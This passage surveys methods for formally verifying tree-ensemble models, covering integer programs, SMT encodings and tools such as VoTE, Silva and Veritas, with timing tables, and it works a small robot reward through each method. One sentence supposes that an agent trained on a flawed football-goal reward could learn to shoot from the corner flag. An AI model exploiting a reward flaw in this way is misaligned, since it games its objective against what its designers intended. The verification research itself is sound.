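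These requirements concern one decision at a time. Checking them shows that the system gives the right instruction in a set of states, but it does not show that aircraft following its instructions stay apart.

### What each formulation can express, and what that costs

An integer program has an objective, so solving it can return the nearest counterexample or the highest score. If the solver is interrupted, branch and bound still provides the best solution found so far and a bound on how much better any remaining solution could be. An SMT solver that times out usually provides no partial result. An SMT solver can still find the nearest counterexample by answering a series of yes-or-no queries. If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the nearest change of decision always lies at one of the model's thresholds. With 15,000 thresholds, a binary search over the candidate distances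 needs about 14 queries.

Rules that combine several conditions are easier to write as a logical formula than as an integer program. A user can write "if the robot is near a wall, or carrying a load and turning, the score must be negative" almost word for word as a formula. An integer program can express the same rule, but the user has to translate each "or" into extra binary variables. Both formulations can include two copies of the model in one problem, and later work uses this to compare pairs of inputs and prove monotonicity.

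In VoTE, a property is an ordinary program that checks a box of inputs and a range of outputs, so it can use functions that linear constraints cannot express, such as the exponentials in a softmax. VoTE also emulates the 32-bit arithmetic of the libraries that train the models, whereas the SMT encodings use exact numbers and can miss rounding effects. However, VoTE does not find the nearest counterexample, and because it checks one box at a time, it is not suited to properties that link two distant inputs.

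The published times do not reliably rank the tools. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani declined to compare VoTE with the two SMT tools because the models and test conditions differed too much. On digit-recognition models with 50 boosted trees of depth 10 and changes of one grey level, VoTE averaged about two seconds per image on a desktop processor, while VeriGB left 8.5% of images undecided after ten minutes each on a 36-core machine. The two sets of models were trained with different libraries, so the tools account for only part of that gap.

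In *Formal Reasoning about Input-Output Relations of Tree Ensembles*, a summary of this line of research, Törnblom names the number of trees and their depth as the main factors that make a model hard to verify. He also finds that having few input features helps, because contradictory combinations turn up early. A reward over half a dozen measured quantities, like the collision detector's inputs, is therefore easier to verify than a reward over raw pixels. Devos and colleagues likewise saw the exponential growth in the number of boxes as VoTE's limit. The Linköping work has since moved on to explanations, and Linköping University's *John Törnblom* page lists a 2026 article on minimum-cost sufficient reasons for an ensemble's prediction. For plain robustness checks, methods that search through overlapping leaves were faster than integer programming by the end of 2019.

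## Searching combinations of leaves directly (2019–2024)

In an integer program for a tree ensemble, the main variables correspond to the thresholds. From 2019, several research groups used variables for the leaves instead. Their programs choose one leaf from each tree so that the input regions of the chosen leaves, which are boxes, all overlap. Each combination corresponds to a set of real inputs, and its score is the sum of the chosen leaves' values. VoTE already listed these combinations one by one. Chen and colleagues represented the problem as a graph, which they used to identify when an exact answer takes little computation and to compute a sound bound otherwise.

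### A single tree

With one tree there is nothing to combine. A program walks through the tree once, tightening one side of the current box at each test, until it has the box of every leaf. It then measures how far the input $x$ is from each box. In a feature where $x$ already lies within the box's limits, the gap is zero. Otherwise it is the difference between $x$ and the nearest limit. If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the nearest counterexample lies at

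$$r^* = \min_{i \,:\, v_i \ne y_0} \ \max_j \ \text{gap}_j(x, B^i),$$

where $B^i$ is the box of leaf $i$, $v_i$ is the leaf's decision and $y_0$ is the decision for $x$.

Suppose the operator accepted the robot's state whenever tree 2 alone gave a positive value. The state $d = 3$, $v = 4$ reaches leaf b1 and is accepted. Only leaf b3 has a negative value, and its box requires a speed of at least 5 and a distance of at least 2. The gaps are therefore 1 and 0, so $r^* = 1$.

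The time for this check is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. Finding the highest reward in a region is just as fast, because it is the largest value among the leaves whose boxes intersect the region. A single-tree reward, like those Bewley and Lecue learned, therefore needs no solver for such questions.

### A graph of overlapping leaves

For an ensemble, Chen and colleagues draw one node for each leaf and join two nodes with an edge if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge runs between two different trees. The robot's reward has five leaves and four edges, a1–b1, a1–b2, a2–b1 and a2–b3, which happen to form a chain:

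```
b2 (+2) --- a1 (-3) --- b1 (+1) --- a2 (+1) --- b3 (-1)
```

Each edge is one of the four cells, and its score is the sum of the values at its two ends. From left to right the scores are −1, −2, 2 and 0. The two best leaves, a2 and b2, have no edge between them, so no state can score 3.

With more than two trees, the chosen leaves must all share a common point. Every two of them must therefore overlap, which makes them a clique, a set of nodes in which every two are joined. Chen and colleagues proved that overlapping in pairs is also enough. For each feature, a box allows an interval that includes its lower limit but not its upper limit. (If a box has no lower limit, the feature's smallest possible value can serve as one.) The highest of the lower limits belongs to an interval that overlaps all the others, so it is below every upper limit. It is also at least as high as every lower limit,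 so it lies in all the intervals. These values, one for each feature, are the coordinates of a point inside every box.

The proof depends on the regions being boxes. Three thin slanted strips can cross in pairs, like the sides of a triangle, without all three sharing a point.

The highest score is therefore the largest sum over cliques that contain one leaf from each tree. Chen and colleagues used known results on such graphs to bound the time for an exact answer. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, the time grows no faster than the smaller of

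$$n^K \quad \text{and} \quad (2Kn)^d.$$

The second expression is polynomial in the size of the ensemble if the number of features is fixed. For 100 trees with 8 leaves each, it is about 2.6 million with two features and above $10^{19}$ with six, while $8^{100}$ has 91 digits. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result from Kantchelian and colleagues, because their construction uses one feature for every variable of the logical formula, so the number of features grows with the problem.

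### Merging trees level by level

Most ensembles have too many trees and features for a program to list every clique, so Chen and colleagues designed a method that can stop before listing them all. It divides the trees into small groups, such as pairs, and lists every combination of overlapping leaves within each group. Each combination becomes a new node whose box is the overlap of its leaves' boxes and whose value is the sum of their values. Because the overlap of several boxes is itself a box, the method can treat each new node as a leaf.

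Adding up the highest node score in each group gives an upper bound on the total score, because every input falls into exactly one node per group. The program can then merge groups, which rules out more impossible combinations and can tighten the bound but never loosen it. When only one group is left, the bound is the exact maximum.

Before any merging, the bound for the robot is $1 + 2 = 3$. Merging the two trees leaves the four edges of the chain, and the best of these scores 2. No trees remain to merge, so 2 is exact. If the reward had two more trees whose best overlapping pair of leaves scored 4, the bound after the first level would be $2 + 4 = 6$. A second level of merging would determine whether the two best pairs can occur together.

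To check robustness, the program discards the leaves outside the chosen radius, as VeriGB does. If the bound on the remaining leaves shows that the decision cannot change, the radius is safe. A ten-step binary search then finds the largest radius that the bound can prove safe.

Chen and colleagues tested boosted models for nine datasets, with 4 to 1,000 trees of depth 4 to 8, and compared the radius they could prove with the true radius computed by MILP. The largest time saving was on HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 features. For a model with 300 trees of depth 8, MILP took 68 minutes per input and merging took 1.3 seconds. The proved radius was 79% of the true one. On MNIST, with 200 trees, the two radii agreed to three decimal places, and merging took five seconds where MILP took six minutes. On a diabetes model with only 20 trees, merging was about three times as fast as MILP.

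The bound was loosest on webspam, a dataset of web pages, where the radius it proved was on average two thirds of the true radius. Between those two radii, the model is robust but the method cannot prove it. The percentages are approximate for the largest models, because MILP was so slow that the researchers ran it on only 50 of the 500 inputs.

Two other ways of computing a bound were less efficient. Letting every variable in the integer program take fractional values needed 50 minutes per input on HIGGS and proved only an eighth of the true radius. Chen and colleagues also used the edges between neighbouring groups, following paths through the graph from the first group to the last and keeping the best total. On HIGGS this raised the proved radius from 79% to 82% of the true one but increased the time from 1.3 to 22 seconds.

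The same experiments included models trained to resist worst-case changes. On MNIST, this training left accuracy at 98.0% and raised the average distance to the nearest counterexample from about 3 grey levels to 67. Merging proved that the model classifies 78% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 51 grey levels per pixel.

The method accepts any box as its region, not only a neighbourhood of one input. A designer could use it to bound a reward over all states with a distance below 2, or over the whole state space. Inputs in a larger region reach more leaves, so the bounds become looser and the merging slower.

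### Splitting boxes until the answer is clear

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) applies a program analysis technique from the 1970s to the problem. Abstract interpretation evaluates a program once on a simple shape that contains many inputs, and any approximation must include every output those inputs could produce. The paper's tool, Silva, uses boxes as the shapes.

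For a given box, Silva finds the leaves each tree could reach and computes the lowest and highest possible score of every class. It rules out a class if its highest score is below another class's lowest. For example, if four classes have the ranges 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, only the first and third can win. If only the original class remains, the decision is the same throughout the box. If the original class has been ruled out, every input in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise, Silva splits the box along the leaves of the next tree and repeats the check on each piece.

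Suppose the robot's operator accepts scores above 0 and wants to know whether every state within 1.5 of $(3, 4)$ is accepted. The box runs from 1.5 to 4.5 in distance and from 2.5 to 5.5 in speed. It overlaps all five leaves, so the score could lie anywhere from −4 to 3. Because this range includes both accepted and rejected scores, Silva splits the box along tree 1. In the part with a distance below 2, the score is between −2 and −1, so the operator rejects every state there. Silva can stop and return this whole part as a set of counterexamples.

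Abstract interpretation often raises false alarms because the shapes include inputs that the program can never receive. Silva eliminates these alarms by refinement, which splits boxes at the trees' threshold tests. Each split cuts a box into two smaller boxes and adds no inputs to either. After Silva has split along every tree, each remaining box lies inside a single leaf of each tree and has one exact score. Ranzato and Zanella used this to prove that the algorithm always gives the correct answer if it has enough time. Boxes would lose precision on trees whose tests combine features, and Ranzato and Zanella recommend octagons for tests on the sum or difference of two features.

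The 2019 revision of VoTE also bounds a box first and splits it only if necessary. Unlike this version, Silva starts with the pieces most likely to contain a counterexample and returns the counterexamples it finds.

Ranzato and Zanella ran Silva on all 10,000 MNIST test images, allowing each pixel to change by one grey level and setting a limit of one second per image. For a random forest with 25 trees of depth 25, which classified 96.2% of the images correctly, Silva determined whether the decision was stable on every image and took 29 seconds in total. With 50 trees of the same depth, it took 15 minutes and left about 3% of the images undecided. Two forests with 25 trees of depth 25 differed only in the formula that training used to choose the tests. Their accuracies were 96.2% and 96.1%, but they differed more in robustness, with stable decisions on 39% and 32% of the images.

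Silva was usually faster than VoTE on the same machine. On a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 10, Silva took two and a half minutes for the whole test set and VoTE took 16 minutes. With 150 trees, VoTE did not finish in seven hours. Silva, with a limit of one minute per image, finished in just over two and a half hours and left fewer than 1% of the images undecided. The robustness figures from the two tools differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, although two exact tools should agree completely on the same model. Ranzato and Zanella could not explain the difference. The accuracies also differed slightly, which suggests that the tools were checking separately trained models.

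A second dataset, Sensorless, contains 48 measurements of the electric current in working and faulty motor drives. A forest of 20 trees of depth 15 classified 99.9% of the test cases correctly, but it was robust on only 20% of them when each feature could change by 1% of its range. The average checking time is a poor guide to how long a particular proof will take. For a boosted model with 25 trees of depth 7, the average was 0.8 seconds per case, but one case took almost 23 minutes.

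### Following the most promising leaves

Silva returns a yes or no for a given region. A designer may instead want to know the highest score in a region, or how much a change in one feature can move the score. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, had already used logic solvers to ask what a model could predict for an input that is only partly described. Their next tool, Veritas, treats all these questions as versions of one optimisation problem:

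$$\max_{x_1, x_2} \ f_2(x_2) - f_1(x_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x_1, x_2),$$

where $C$ stands for the constraints on the two inputs. If $f_1$ is zero everywhere, the answer is the highest score of $f_2$. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the same model and the inputs may differ only in one feature, the answer is that feature's largest effect.

The merging method inspired the search in Veritas, but Devos and colleagues found that each extra level of merging added too much time and memory. On ten inputs from the forestry dataset Covertype, two levels took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds. A fourth used up 8 gigabytes of memory before producing a result. A user with five seconds could therefore run only two levels, leaving most of that time unused. Merging also uses most of its computation on low-scoring combinations, which do not affect the maximum.

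Veritas adds one leaf at a time and always continues with the most promising partial choice. It uses A*, a standard search method that route planners also use. A partial choice $s$ contains leaves from the first $m$ trees. Its estimate is

$$\hat f(s) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nu^k}_{\text{chosen leaves}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{k=m+1}^{M} \ \max_{\text{leaves of tree } k \text{ that overlap } s} \nu^k_j}_{\text{best case for the other trees}}.$$

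The second sum includes, for each remaining tree, the best leaf that overlaps the box of the leaves chosen so far. These best leaves may not overlap each other, so the estimate can be too high but never too low.

For the robot, the search begins with no leaves and an estimate of 3. It then tries both leaves of tree 1:

- With a1, the best overlapping leaf in tree 2 is b2, and the estimate is $-3 + 2 = -1$.
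- With a2, the best overlapping leaf is b1, and the estimate is $1 + 1 = 2$.

The search continues from a2 and finds complete choices with scores of 2 (a2 and b1) and 0 (a2 and b3). No estimate still open is higher than 2, so 2 is the maximum. The search skips the combinations that contain a1 because their estimate of −1 means that none of them can reach 2.

If the user stops the search early, the highest estimate among the open partial choices is an upper bound on the true maximum. This bound starts at the sum of best leaves and falls as the search proceeds. A lower bound requires at least one complete choice, and plain A* may take a long time to reach one. Veritas therefore also runs a version that multiplies the second sum by a number $\epsilon$ below 1. This favours partial choices that already include many trees, so the search reaches complete choices quickly. Each complete choice corresponds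 to a real input, whose score is a lower bound. The true maximum is at most that score divided by $\epsilon$ if no leaf has a negative value, which can be ensured by adding a constant to each tree. With $\epsilon = 0.8$ and a score of 4, for example, the maximum is at most 5. Veritas raises $\epsilon$ step by step, and with enough time and memory the upper and lower bounds meet.

Constraints can shorten the search. For example, if exactly one of several on/off features must be on, Veritas drops a partial choice of leaves as soon as its box requires two of those features to be on.

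In the worst case, search time still grows exponentially with the number of trees, as it does for merging. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* avoids this by restricting the form of the trees during training.

### Speed against the integer program

Devos and colleagues compared the three methods on boosted models with the same numbers of trees and depths that Chen and colleagues used. The table gives the average time per input to find the distance to the nearest counterexample. For merging and Veritas, which return a guaranteed lower bound on this distance, it also shows the average bound as a share of the true distance.

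| Dataset | Trees | MILP (exact) | Merging | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 80 | 37 s | 56.9% in 2.9 s | 99.2% in 0.5 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 85 s | 86.8% in 0.3 s | 90.8% in 6.5 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 2,640 s | 46.3% in 2.9 s | 88.1% in 1.5 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 9.3 s | 90.0% in 2.8 s | 99.5% in 0.3 s |
| MNIST | 200 | 30 s | 83.5% in 4.3 s | 85.5% in 2.2 s |
| webspam | 100 | 36 s | 68.5% in 1.2 s | 94.7% in 1.3 s |
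| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 0.7 s | 91.7% in 0.07 s | 95.1% in 1.6 s |

Veritas had the tighter bound on every dataset and was 13 to 1,828 times faster than MILP on the first six. On the last, MILP found the exact answer in less time than Veritas needed for a bound, although this model had the most trees. Devos and colleagues could not explain this result, but noted that newer versions of Gurobi solve these programs faster than earlier papers reported. For the same task, Chen and colleagues had measured 23 seconds per image for MILP on their own model.

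Stopping branch and bound early would have saved little time, because its bounds stayed loose almost to the end. The MILP runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved 12 minutes. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the true distance.

In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) timed MILP and Veritas on ten datasets with 10,000 inputs each. For boosted models, MILP took between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours per dataset, and Veritas between 6 seconds and 12 minutes. The comparison somewhat favours Veritas, because it only looked for a counterexample within a fixed distance, while MILP searched for the nearest one. Random forests were harder for both. MILP reached the six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets, and Veritas took between one minute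 and three hours.

### How often the answer was exact

Robustness checks are relatively easy because they involve only the leaves near one input. The hardest problem of this kind is finding the highest score over the whole input space, which a reward designer would want to know. In an earlier version of the Veritas paper, Devos and colleagues covered this range of difficulty by searching for the highest score under random limits on the features, which left between about 10% and nearly all of the leaves reachable. The table shows how often Veritas and merging found the exact maximum within 30 seconds for boosted trees of depth 3 to 8. Each entry covers 360 problems.

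| Dataset | Features | Method | 25 trees | 100 trees | 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 10 | Veritas | 100% | 98.9% | 86.7% |
| | | Merging | 74.2% | 26.7% | 17.5% |
| Covertype | 54 | Veritas | 100% | 81.1% | 46.4% |
| | | Merging | 42.5% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Higgs | 33 | Veritas | 74.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| | | Merging | 16.4% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Allstate (insurance claims) | 130 | Veritas | 85.8% | 13.9% | 10.0% |
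| | | Merging | 11.1% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

Depth mattered as much as the number of trees. On Higgs, Veritas found the exact maximum for 78% of the questions at depth 3 and for 7.5% at depth 8. The number of features alone does not predict difficulty. The dataset with the fewest features was the easiest, but Covertype was easier than Higgs despite having more features.

When Veritas did not finish, its bounds still narrowed down the answer. The lower bound was at least half the upper bound in more than 95% of the questions on three of the datasets, and in 69% on Higgs. Merging did so in only 3% to 11% of cases.

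Whether such an interval is good enough depends on the property. Suppose a reward must never exceed a limit $c$, and a search has stopped with a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on the highest score:

- If $U \le c$, the property holds, even if the exact maximum is still unknown.
- If $L > c$, the property fails, and the input that produced $L$ is a counterexample.
- If $L \le c < U$, the search has not settled the question.

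For the robot, the upper bound is 2 after the first step of the search, which proves the limit of 2.5. Disproving the limit of 1.5 takes one more step, in which Veritas finds a state that scores 2. In a large ensemble, a property may take seconds to prove if $c$ is far above the true maximum, but as long as finding the maximum if $c$ is just above it.

Two bounds can also give an exact answer before they meet. MNIST pixels have whole-number values, so the distance to the nearest counterexample is also a whole number. If a search has found a counterexample at distance 7 and proved that none exists within 6.2, the answer must be 7. Veritas established the exact distance this way in 99% of 1,260 searches on a model with 50 trees of depth 5.

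### High scores that come from faults in the data

A search for the maximum also shows which inputs a model scores most highly. Devos and colleagues trained 100 trees of depth 4 to predict whether a shot in football will become a goal, then searched for the positions outside the penalty area that the model scored highest. Some were directly in front of the goal, as expected, but others were next to the corner flags, where players rarely score from. The training data contained 11 shots from within five metres of a corner, 8 of which were goals. The likely reason is that people labelled the data by hand and recorded a kick from near the corner as a shot only if it went in or forced a save, and otherwise as a pass or cross.

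The search had found a real feature of the model that came from a mistake in the labels. If a designer used this model as a reward, an agent could learn to shoot from the corner flag.

Another model predicted a YouTube video's view count from the words in its title and description. Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" multiplied the prediction by almost 100,000. Kumar still cites Veritas in 2026 as the tool for verification beyond robustness.

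### Models with more than two classes

Until 2024, tools handled models with several classes by comparing two classes at a time. This is enough to determine whether the original decision can change, since it changes as soon as any one rival overtakes it, but not whether the model can ever choose a particular class. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) show why in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, using a forest of three trees that votes on three classes from a person's age, height and body mass index. One input gives the classes 15, 6 and 18 votes, so the first class beats the second. Another gives 16, 20 and 8 votes, so the first class beats the third. Both pairwise checks succeed, but the first class does not beat both of the others on any input.

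The same problem arises for a policy that scores several actions and takes the one with the highest score. To check whether a robot could ever accelerate near a wall, a verifier has to compare the score for accelerating with the scores for braking and turning in the same state.

Devos and colleagues extended Veritas to solve

$$\max_x \left[ f_0(x) - \max_{c \ne 0} f_c(x) \right],$$

where class 0 is the one in question. If the result is above zero, the model chooses class 0 for some input. If it is below zero, the model never does. For a partial choice of leaves, the new estimate adds the best remaining leaves for class 0 and the worst remaining leaves for each rival, then subtracts the strongest rival's total. This can never be lower than the true value, so the search still finds the true maximum. Replacing the outer maximum with a minimum gives a robustness check, because a result above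 zero proves that the model chooses class 0 for every input in the region.

They tested 136,000 such questions on seven datasets, with boosted models of 5 to 20 trees per class and random forests of 10 to 40 trees. The models were small enough for every search to finish, so all the answers were exact. On a synthetic dataset with two features, the pairwise method was inconclusive in 2% of cases for boosted models and in 5% for forests. On the other six datasets it was inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases.

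The new search took about a second or less per question on average. On boosted models it was much slower than the pairwise method, because it has to consider the trees of all the classes at once. For example, a boosted model for recognising 26 letters, with 20 trees per class, has 520 trees. In a random forest every tree votes on all the classes, so the number of trees doesn't grow with the number of classes, and the new search was faster than the pairwise checks on four of the seven datasets. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues have since used Veritas to check policies over whole sequences of actions, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

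## How checking time grows, and training models that are quick to check (2019–2025)

Faster search methods delay the exponential growth in checking time but do not remove it. From 2019, some researchers instead restricted the trees that training may build, so that an exact check would be quick on every input.

### What makes a check slow

In the July 2025 paper *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Benedict Gerlach, Marie Anastacio and Holger Hoos measured how checking time grows. They solved the integer program from Kantchelian and colleagues with SCIP, an open-source solver, on one processor core. Their six datasets ranged from 178 wine samples to 10,000 payment records, some of them fraudulent. They trained random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. For each forest, they searched for the radius at which about 10% of the correct predictions stop being robust,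 and recorded the solver's total time.

Checking time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth of the trees made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. Proportional growth would give a tenfold saving, and cubic growth a thousandfold one. The growth with depth may be steeper than it looks, because deeper forests lost their robustness at smaller radii on the more complex datasets, which left the solver smaller regions to search.

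The size of the region also strongly affects checking time. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues ran Silva, the tool that splits boxes until the answer is clear, on a boosted model that tells T-shirts from dresses in pictures. With ten seconds per image, Silva left about 2% of the images undecided at a radius of 0.005, 24% at 0.01 and 42% at 0.015.

Extra time helps little on the hardest inputs. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* reports a test of the verifier Silva on a random forest of 101 trees of depth 6 that tells a handwritten 2 from a 6. Of about 4,200 images, 434 were undecided after one second per image, 190 after a minute and 166 after three minutes. Those 166 were still undecided after ten minutes.

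More features can make a check harder or easier. Shared features help tools such as VoTE, which discard contradictory combinations of leaves. But if no two trees share a feature, and each feature can vary independently within its limits, every combination of reachable leaves is possible. The lowest score in the region can then be found without a search, by adding up each tree's lowest reachable leaf. The hard cases are in between, where trees share features and their lowest leaves may be incompatible.

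The distance measure determines whether changing one feature limits how much the others can change. If the radius limits the largest change in any one feature, every feature can change by the full radius at once. If it limits the total change, changing one feature leaves less for the others, and an exact check has to find the most damaging way to divide the total among them.

### Boosted ensembles against random forests

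In a second experiment, the Aachen group compared eight training methods, six of them meant to make models more robust. They tuned every method for accuracy and robustness, allowed 48 hours per method and dataset for training, tuning and checking, and repeated the experiment seven times. Checking took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. On any one dataset, checking took about 100 times as long for the slowest method as for the fastest.

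Standard boosted ensembles were about ten times faster to check than standard random forests, which agrees with the timings from Cascioli and colleagues. But tuning gave each method its own number of trees and depth, so the Aachen group could not tell how much of the gap came from size. The boosted models were also less robust, which may have shortened the checks, since a solver can stop at the first counterexample. Two of the methods for training forests have no results on the three largest datasets, mostly because they ran out of time.

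Training time was a poor guide to checking time. Two methods that train robust forests in a few seconds or less produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train. This matters when tuning a model for robustness, because every candidate must be checked.

### Trees with a single test

The simplest way to avoid the worst case is to allow each tree only one test. Such trees are called decision stumps. Each stump depends on one feature, so the stumps can be grouped by feature and the score becomes

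$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j(x_j),$$

where $g_j$ is a staircase with a step at each threshold on feature $j$.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into an exact check for the largest-change distance. For each feature, their program sorts the thresholds and finds the lowest step within the radius. The sum of these steps is the lowest score in the region. With $T$ stumps, the check takes time proportional to $T \log T$. Summing the highest steps over each feature's full range would similarly give the highest score of a stump-based reward over the whole input space.

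The drawback is that features cannot interact in a sum of stumps, so a given change in speed has the same effect at every distance. The robot's reward doesn't have this form, since going faster raises its score near an obstacle and lowers it elsewhere. Using stumps would prevent that fault, but they also couldn't represent a sensible reward for driving fast only in the open.

For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein used a sound but inexact bound, the sum of each tree's lowest reachable leaf, and trained the trees to do well under it. On MNIST, the resulting model had a guaranteed error of at most 12.5% even if every pixel changed by up to 30% of its range. A crude bound can therefore give strong guarantees for a model trained to suit it. In the Aachen comparison, their training method achieved the best or joint-best robust accuracy on four of the six datasets. On the fraud data, however,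 training a model took 47 minutes, compared with a third of a second for a standard forest.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, asked whether stumps stay easy under other distances. Suppose a state scores 7, the operator accepts scores above 0, and three stumps on three different features can lower the score:

| Feature | Change needed to cross the threshold | Drop in score |
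|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

- If each feature may change by up to 4, all three thresholds are within reach. The score can fall by 11, to −4.
- If any two features may change by any amount, the worst choice is the two largest drops. The score can fall by 8, to −1.
- If the changes may add up to at most 5, the worst choice is B and C. The score can fall only by 6, to 1, and the operator still accepts the state.

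In the second case, where the distance counts changed features, an exact check remains fast because it needs only a sorted list of score drops. The third case is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Here an item's weight is the change needed, and its value is the drop in score. Wang and colleagues used this correspondence to prove that checking stumps is NP-complete for total change, straight-line distance and the rest of that family of measures.

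They also designed a fast, sound bound for these distances. It divides the allowance into small steps, works through the features one at a time, and records the lowest possible score for each amount of the allowance used. Rounding can only lower the computed score, so the bound stays sound.

### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

The Venice group wanted a restriction that still allows trees with several tests. They proposed what they call verifiable learning, which means training only models from a class that an exact check can handle quickly. Their class is the large-spread ensemble. Let $k$ be the radius of the planned check. Whenever two different trees test the same feature, against thresholds $v$ and $v'$, the ensemble must satisfy

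$$|v - v'| > 2k.$$

A feature can move by at most $k$ in either direction, so its possible values span a range of width $2k$. That range can contain several thresholds from the same tree, but never thresholds from two different trees. Each feature can therefore affect at most one tree. Changes that cause errors in two different trees must use different features, so an attacker can make both changes at once.

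The robot's two trees both test distance against 2, so the gap is 0 and the condition fails at every radius. Within 1.5 of the state $d = 3$, $v = 4$, the lowest reachable leaves, a1 and b3, add up to −4. Their boxes do not overlap, so no state reaches both, and the true lowest score is −2.

If the distance threshold in tree 2 is 6 instead of 2, the condition holds, because the gap between the distance thresholds is 4, which is more than $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, and only tree 2 tests speed. From $d = 3$, the distance can vary between 1.5 and 4.5, which reaches the threshold in tree 1 but not the one in tree 2. The lowest reachable leaves are then a1 (−3) and b1 (+1), and their sum, −2, is the score of a real state, $(1.5, 4)$. From $d = 5$, only the threshold in tree 2 is within reach, and from $d = 4$ neither is. The sum of the lowest reachable leaves is exact wherever the robot starts.

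Changing the threshold also changes the reward. A robot at $d = 3$ and $v = 6$ used to score 0 and now scores 3, which is more than any other slow or fast state scores outside that band. Training has to find thresholds that are far apart and still fit the data.

The first large-spread ensembles, in 2023, were forests in which every tree casts one vote. To check an input, a program finds, for each tree, the smallest change that makes it vote wrongly, then sorts the trees by the size of that change. In a forest of 101 trees, an attacker needs 51 wrong votes, and the smallest change that produces them combines the 51 smallest changes. If the combined change is larger than $k$, the decision is robust. With $m$ trees and $N$ nodes in total, this takes time proportional to $N + m \log m$ for every distance in the family.

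### Why boosted trees are harder

In a boosted ensemble, trees contribute different amounts, so the smallest changes may not be the most damaging. Calzavara and colleagues extended the method to such ensembles in 2024 and published the final version in 2025. For the largest-change distance, the extension is simple because changing one feature does not limit how far the others can change. The program adds up the lowest reachable leaf value of every tree, in time proportional to $N$. Andriushchenko and Hein used the same sum as a bound, and the spread condition makes it exact. Adding up the highest reachable leaf values instead would give the highest reward near a state.

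The problem stays NP-hard for the other distances. The knapsack construction from Wang and colleagues already satisfies the spread condition, because each of its stumps tests a different feature. Calzavara and colleagues gave a separate proof based on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a set of whole numbers add up to a target. Their proof also covers the distance that counts changed features. The problem is easy for stumps under that distance, because crossing any threshold changes one feature. In a deeper tree, reaching one leaf may require changing two features and reaching another five, so the leaves again differ in how much change they require.

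Knapsack problems with small whole-number weights are nevertheless quick to solve. Let $c_{ij}$ be the price of reaching leaf $j$ of tree $i$, and $g_{ij}$ the resulting drop in score. The largest drop that the first $i$ trees can produce with an allowance of $q$ is

$$M[i,q] = \max\Big( M[i-1,\,q],\ \max_{j:\, c_{ij} \le q} \big( M[i-1,\; q - c_{ij}] + g_{ij} \big) \Big).$$

The first term uses none of the allowed feature changes on tree $i$, and the second uses some of them to reach one of its leaves. With $m$ trees of depth $D$ and at most $k$ changed features, the work is proportional to $m \cdot k \cdot 2^D$. For 100 trees of depth 6 and three changed features, that is about 19,000 steps.

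This running time is called pseudo-polynomial because it grows with the numeric value of the allowance. For total change, the amounts of change are usually decimals, so the program first multiplies them by a power of ten to get whole numbers. Each extra decimal place makes the calculation take ten times as long. Users can save time by rounding the amounts down and the allowance up. They may then get false alarms, but they will not miss a real counterexample.

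### Accuracy lost and time gained

Ordinary training almost never produces a large spread. The Venice group found that any two trees from a standard forest broke the condition, because trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Their 2023 program therefore trains several times as many trees as it needs, selects those with the fewest conflicts, and pushes the remaining conflicting thresholds apart. The boosted version modifies LightGBM, a popular training library, so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot use any threshold on that feature within $2k$ of it. Training has to stop if no usable thresholds remain.

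The table compares ensembles of 101 trees at the largest radius tested on each dataset. "Robust" is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly everywhere within the radius. A range means that Silva left some inputs undecided.

| Dataset | Ordinary voting forest | Large-spread voting forest | Large-spread boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt or dress | 96% correct, 50–52% robust | 92% correct, 89% robust | 97% correct, 88% robust |
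| Digit 2 or 6 | 99% correct, 62–72% robust | 99% correct, 94% robust | 99% correct, 99% robust |
| Web spam | 94% correct, 81% robust | 85% correct, 82% robust | 97% correct, 96% robust |

The voting forests lost up to nine percentage points of accuracy on these datasets, and ten on a fourth, a malware dataset. Boosting recovered most of the loss, probably because each new tree corrects earlier trees' errors. Large-spread boosted ensembles were as accurate as ordinary boosted ensembles on all three datasets for the largest-change distance, and lost at most three points for the other distances. Robustness usually improved as a side effect, but it fell from 72% to 66% on clothing images when the total change to an image could reach 0.15.

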